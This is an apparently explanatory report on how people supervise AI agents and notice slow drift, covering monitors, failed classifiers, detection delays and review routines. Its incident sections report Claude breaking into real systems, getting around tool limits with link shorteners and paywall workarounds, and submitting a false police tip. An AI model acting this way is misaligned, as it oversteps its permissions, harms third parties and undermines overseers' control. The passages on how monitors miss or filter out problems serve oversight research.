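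Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, did better and reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a clear advantage over a supervisor who reads the trace the next day. But the monitor works because escaping a test is a recognisable act. The billing agent's drift consists mostly of files it doesn't open, so there may be no single action to block.

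Anthropic's second-stage filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. As thezvi points out, this may be tolerable if the losses are random, since repeated problems would still be found. It is more serious if the filter regularly discards the same kind of problem. Without a filter of this kind, however, false alarms would take up most of the 50 readings.

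A monitor may also stop working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes a classifier for dangerous biology requests that did not run on a stream of contractor feedback from May 2025 to April 2026. The stream contained about 133 million conversations with roughly 50,000 people. A setting intended for internal testing had turned off both the blocking and the log entries that would have marked suspicious conversations, so the people responsible saw no flags, just as they would have if the classifier had run and found nothing.

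Claude Sonnet 5 then scanned the stored conversations to check what had happened, and people reviewed 62 that it had marked as high risk, excluding those from deliberate safety tests. They found no case of misuse in which Claude had given an attacker usable help. The review was possible only because the company had kept the conversations even though the classifier had never marked them.

### How long the incidents went unnoticed

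Nobody at Anthropic noticed the break-ins when they happened, although each run involved between roughly ten and 34 hours of active work. According to a letter to the company from the office of US Rep. Casar, which cites Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident then known occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure two days earlier, not because of an alarm.

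Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and the agents found three incidents. The search missed another set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. One of these contained a fourth break-in, which had happened that January. The agents could search quickly, but they relied on someone to give them the right transcripts.

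Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the software flagged. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to review them. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Less serious incidents came to light in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour the company observed while testing Claude or using it internally. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web tool. Some of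 the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency involved and judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

Wilson (2026), in *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, reports that an AI program submitted a false tip to the city's police on 18 July. Anthropic told the police about it 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic may have discovered the submission earlier and spent some of that time investigating. Companies often learn of faults when the people affected complain, but here the tip had gone to a spam folder.

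| What happened | What led people to it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents recorded a partial refusal in a notebook | Someone noticed slow progress | 3 days |
| Claude broke into real systems (earliest of the first three cases) | A review that began after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure | About 3 months |
| Claude broke into real systems (fourth case) | Staff found transcripts that the first search had missed | About 7 months |
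| Claude submitted a false tip to the police | Anthropic notified the police | 81 days until notification |

These delays are probably longer than usual, because problems that a monitor catches within minutes are rarely published. They also don't show how often monitors fail. Even without a monitor, people usually notice damage that interrupts their work. In another case that thezvi describes, unmonitored agents at Anthropic were discovered and shut down because they had deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident.

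Most drift is harder to search for than these incidents, even after it has happened. The scan of 481 million transcripts could start by looking for web addresses, because a run that had reached the internet would probably contain some. If the billing agent opens three files instead of 12, the transcript contains no such marker, and the run looks unusual only when compared with similar work from the agent's first week.

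## Which working arrangements help supervisors notice drift?

A supervisor who can't read everything has to decide what to read, when to read it, and what to compare it with. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 guide from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh divide oversight into three practices. Steering means setting an agent's limits and guiding it before it starts, monitoring means watching it while it works, and auditing means reconstructing afterwards what it did. They argue that a pause button doesn't help a supervisor who can't tell when to press it.

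Their examples come from fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. The examples show how supervision can fail, but Passi and Singh did not measure which remedy works best. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether any working arrangement helps people notice slow drift in an agent. The available evidence is less direct:

| Arrangement | Evidence from agents | Evidence from other fields |
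|---|---|---|
| Rerunning fixed tasks | Public trackers of pass rates | |
| Chart with a frozen baseline | Simulations | Factory control charts |
| Reading random traces | A test of how well people understand traces | Control-room rounds |
| Reviewing plans and milestones | Users reject far more plans than single actions | |
| Planting faults | A single test of permission prompts | Visual search experiments, airport screening |
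| Bringing in a fresh reader | | Shift handovers |
| Using the customers' version | One company's account of what it missed | |
| Acting on unexplained concerns | One company's account of what it missed | Nurses' worry scores |

### Tasks that stay the same

Reference tasks are a fixed set of jobs that an operator reruns on a schedule, so harder work can't explain a worse result. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. A change in the pass rate on a single day must be about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points with a week's 350 runs and to 2.3 points with 1,400 runs.

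The length limits that Anthropic imposed in April 2026 lasted four days and reduced performance on one evaluation by about 3%. This tracker would complete 200 runs in that time, enough to detect a drop of about seven points or more, so it would probably have missed this smaller one.

An operator can detect drift better by comparing each task with its own past results. When METR reran tasks with GPT-5, about a third always succeeded and a third always failed. If each of the other tasks succeeds half the time, chance will usually move the pass rate on 50 repeated tasks no more than 8 percentage points from a well-measured baseline.

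Work that passes its tests can still be bad. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes, and they would not have accepted many that had passed a benchmark's automated tests. In Passi and Singh's laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. The answer passed because that fly happened to be close to the group average. The lead researcher found the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had worked.

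Supervisors should therefore record the agent's method as well as its answer on reference tasks, and choose tasks where a likely shortcut gives the wrong answer. For the billing agent, one task could be to change how invoices are rounded in a saved copy of the program, followed by a check that a full refund still cancels the charge to the cent. The laboratory team worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task. If the billing prompt told the agent to check the refund file, the supervisor couldn't tell whether the agent would have checked it without being told.

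Fixed tasks also provide a baseline quickly. An operator can run 12 tasks ten times each on the first day, instead of waiting a month while the agent may already be getting worse.

A fresh copy of the agent lacks the notes and history that may have caused the drift, so the operator could run the tasks once with the billing agent's current notes and once without them. If the agent reads fewer files only when it has the notes, they are probably the cause. If it reads fewer files both times, the cause is more likely the model or harness. Neither run would reproduce a habit that built up in one long session, or a bug like the one that affected only sessions left idle for an hour.

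### A chart with a fixed line

Supervisors can chart the agent's ordinary work against a frozen baseline. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown describes a public chart of this kind for Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. Each new model gets its own baseline, the median pass rate from its first 14 days. The old baselines stay on the chart, so a new model's baseline can't hide a decline. The vertical axis always runs from 0 to 100%, so a five-point dip looks equally large in every view.

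Brown treats seven consecutive days below the baseline as a signal. If each day is equally likely to fall above or below it, such a run will occur by chance about once every 254 days. The rule takes about 40 days to detect a lasting fall of half a standard deviation, which is nearly as fast as the cumulative sum described earlier. It raises more false alarms, but anyone can apply it by looking at the chart. Brown sells a service for switching between models and so has an interest in drawing attention to drift, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

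AWS recommends tracking an agent's behaviour as well as its results, including which tools it chooses and how often it hands a problem to a person. It also suggests showing model and configuration changes alongside these measures. This takes little effort once the software exists, but somebody still has to review the data.

### Reading whole traces

Random selection stops supervisors from checking only the work they already distrust, but whole traces take a long time to read. Passi and Singh describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about US presidents' birthplaces. Reading the messages at 250 words a minute would take about half an hour.

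Better displays can help supervisors review an agent's run faster. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, built VibeTrace, which draws the run as a branching diagram. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about traces, half using the diagrams and half using ordinary logs. With the diagrams, they got 95% right and took an average of 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the logs.

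These are large gains, but each question told people what to look for in a short extract. A supervisor reading a random trace must first suspect a problem. VibeTrace marks errors in red, but it doesn't show files the agent never opened. In a second study, eight experienced users liked the system and most spent the majority of their time on the diagram, though the researchers did not compare VibeTrace with logs. The evidence therefore better supports using VibeTrace to investigate a suspected problem than to notice one.

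VibeTrace also turns users' corrections into reusable instructions for the agent. In a test with simulated feedback, this raised the pass rate from 65% to 68%. Each new instruction changes the harness, so it belongs in the record of changes.

Before looking at the trace, supervisors could list the files a careful programmer would open, so that they notice missing steps. The fruit-fly researcher used a similar expectation. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot of their positions should show two lines moving in opposite directions. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot still looks right if the agent shifts every label by a single video frame, so a quick visual check can't replace an occasional full reading.

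### Plans and milestones

Reviewing a plan takes one careful decision instead of dozens of quick ones, and users reject far more plans than single actions. In Shukla and colleagues' survey, 11 of 21 engineers preferred an agent to check in at important milestones. They also cite a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred intermediate checkpoints over confirming everything at the end. These preferences don't show that people catch more faults at milestones.

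Hedwig, a coding agent built by Shukla and colleagues, adjusts how often it asks for approval. It scores every proposed action, partly on whether the developer has approved or refused similar ones. With one set of preferences, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead but were flagged for later inspection, and those below 0.20 waited for the developer's approval.

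The researchers tested Hedwig with simulated developers. For a cautious developer, a language model judged that four of 11 changes needed approval. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, working from written instructions, asked about only two of the four. For a permissive developer who needed no check-ins, Hedwig asked four times. Each test ran once and involved no human users, so the tests can't show whether Hedwig helps people supervise.

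Hedwig's method could make drift harder to notice. If a supervisor approves a series of increasingly thin edits, the software learns from those approvals to ask less often. Hedwig limits this by continuing to check certain structural changes and by letting developers withdraw trust from one part of a program. Adding some random check-ins that continue regardless of approval history would probably help more.

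Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that agents should pause when they face a tradeoff or a choice between approaches. But an agent that has stopped thinking about refunds won't notice a choice about them, so it won't pause. The operator could set some milestones for pausing in advance, such as every change to a tax rule, and have the harness list the files the agent has opened. Otherwise the supervisor might approve a sensible plan without learning that the agent didn't follow it.

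### Planted faults and fresh readers

Airport X-ray machines can insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags, then show screeners whether they caught them. Planting faults in the same way keeps supervisors from seeing them too rarely and measures how many each person catches. The search experiments described earlier suggest this can work, provided the planted faults closely resemble real ones.

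Suppose the billing agent's supervisor reads ten edits a week, and on average 4% of them contain a silent defect. Adding two edits with planted defects each week raises the share to 20%. After 20 weeks, the supervisor will have seen 40 planted defects. If they caught 16, their catch rate would be 40%, plus or minus about 15 percentage points. The company should also count how often the supervisor flags sound edits.

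To test whether supervisors notice drift, the company could run a copy of the agent with instructions to read slightly fewer files each week, and mix its edits with those the supervisor reviews. Each test would take weeks, so the company would need to pool results from many supervisors. It would also have to keep the planted edits out of the live program, and supervisors might start dismissing real faults as tests.

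Like the supervisor who arrived for the next shift at Three Mile Island, a second reader who hasn't followed the agent's work has no explanation to defend. If two readers each have an independent 40% chance of catching a defect, at least one will catch it 64% of the time. If each has only an 8% chance, that falls to 15%. A second reader also helps less if both readers share blind spots.

To check for drift, the second reader could compare five pairs of similar edits, each with one edit from the agent's first week and one from this week, with the dates removed. They would choose the more thorough edit in each pair, so they wouldn't have to remember the baseline. If nothing had changed, there would be a 1 in 32 chance of their choosing the older edit in all five pairs.

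### Staff use and unexplained concerns

Employees who use the same version of an agent as customers may encounter its faults first. Anthropic promised more of this after the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, but employees also need to use the default settings and sometimes leave sessions idle. Most users kept the lower default effort setting even after Anthropic added notices about it, so employees who choose a higher one won't experience what those customers do.

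Releasing a change gradually also gives supervisors a comparison. If 15 billing agents use the old harness and 15 use the new one, and each makes ten edits a day, supervisors would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of one file per edit after about three days. This assumes that both groups do similar work and that edits vary as much as in the original example. This comparison would reveal a bad update but not a habit that takes months to develop.

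Supervisors sometimes have concerns they can't explain, as did the testers whom OpenAI overruled. *Introducing* (Benenson, 2026) describes Code Canary, which asks developers for a ten-second rating of an agent's code and of how many corrections it needed, then publishes pooled results by language and type of task. Annoyed developers may be more likely to submit ratings, so a company would learn more by asking every supervisor for a weekly score, as researchers did with nurses.

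A score also needs to lead to action. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or demand a rerun. Otherwise the supervisor may become a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control.

The response to an objection can be modest, such as a one-day pause. In the earlier example of model updates, 23% of testers' objections were right, so a company that paused after every objection would pause between four and five updates for each bad one it caught. The pauses would be worthwhile if releasing a bad update did more harm than about four and a half days of delay.

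### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to monitor a system's operation, including to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. The provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

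These rules were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027. The rules will apply to systems embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028, and systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. High-risk uses include employment, education and credit decisions, so the rules would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not the billing agent.

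Article 14 doesn't set a minimum detection rate or mention slow change. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Article makes providers responsible for awareness of automation bias, although the organisation using the system controls many of the causes, such as workload and training. They warn that providers may simply add a notice. Urging people to pay attention did nothing to prevent the vigilance decrement, so there is little reason to expect a notice alone to help much. Measures that make people more suspicious could also lead them to reject correct output.

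### A week with the billing agent

The routine below combines several of these arrangements. Its times and limits are examples, which a company would have to adjust to its own agent.

| Day | Who looks | At what | What triggers a closer look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Supervisor, 10 minutes | Last week's files read per edit, on a chart with the first week's average and all updates marked | An average below ten |
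| Tuesday | Supervisor, 10 minutes | Results of 12 reference tasks, run three times each with the agent's current notes | An average at least 1.5 files below the first day's |
| Wednesday | Supervisor, two hours | Three randomly chosen sessions in full | The agent skipped a file that the supervisor expected it to open and has no accurate note about it |
| Thursday | A colleague, 30 minutes | Five undated pairs of old and new edits | The colleague judges the older edit more thorough in all five |
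| Friday | Both, 15 minutes | Planted faults caught and missed, and a worry score from 0 to 4 | Either person gives a 3 or 4, with or without a reason |

The routine takes the two people about three hours and 20 minutes in total. If anything triggers a closer look, the supervisor reads 20 recent edits in full and checks whether the unread files mattered, and an engineer reruns the reference tasks without the agent's notes. Meanwhile, the supervisor can delay for a day any edit that affects payments, without asking permission.

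In the original example, the number of files the agent read per edit fell by about 1.3 each week. Suppose the cause was the agent's outdated note that invoices and refunds share a rounding function. The reference tasks would probably show this drop on Tuesday of the third week. When the engineer reran the tasks without the notes, the agent would read about 12 files again. The supervisor could then find and correct the note, along with any later notes that relied on it, and check the following Tuesday's results to see whether the correction had worked.

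If the agent had instead been copying habits from its own recent history, the reference tasks might show nothing. Supervisors would then see the fall on the chart the following Monday, when the third week's average came in at about 9.4, unless one of the readers had already noticed it. A decline of only 0.15 files a week would take about ten weeks to reach the limit of 1.5 files, even if it showed up fully in the reference tasks.
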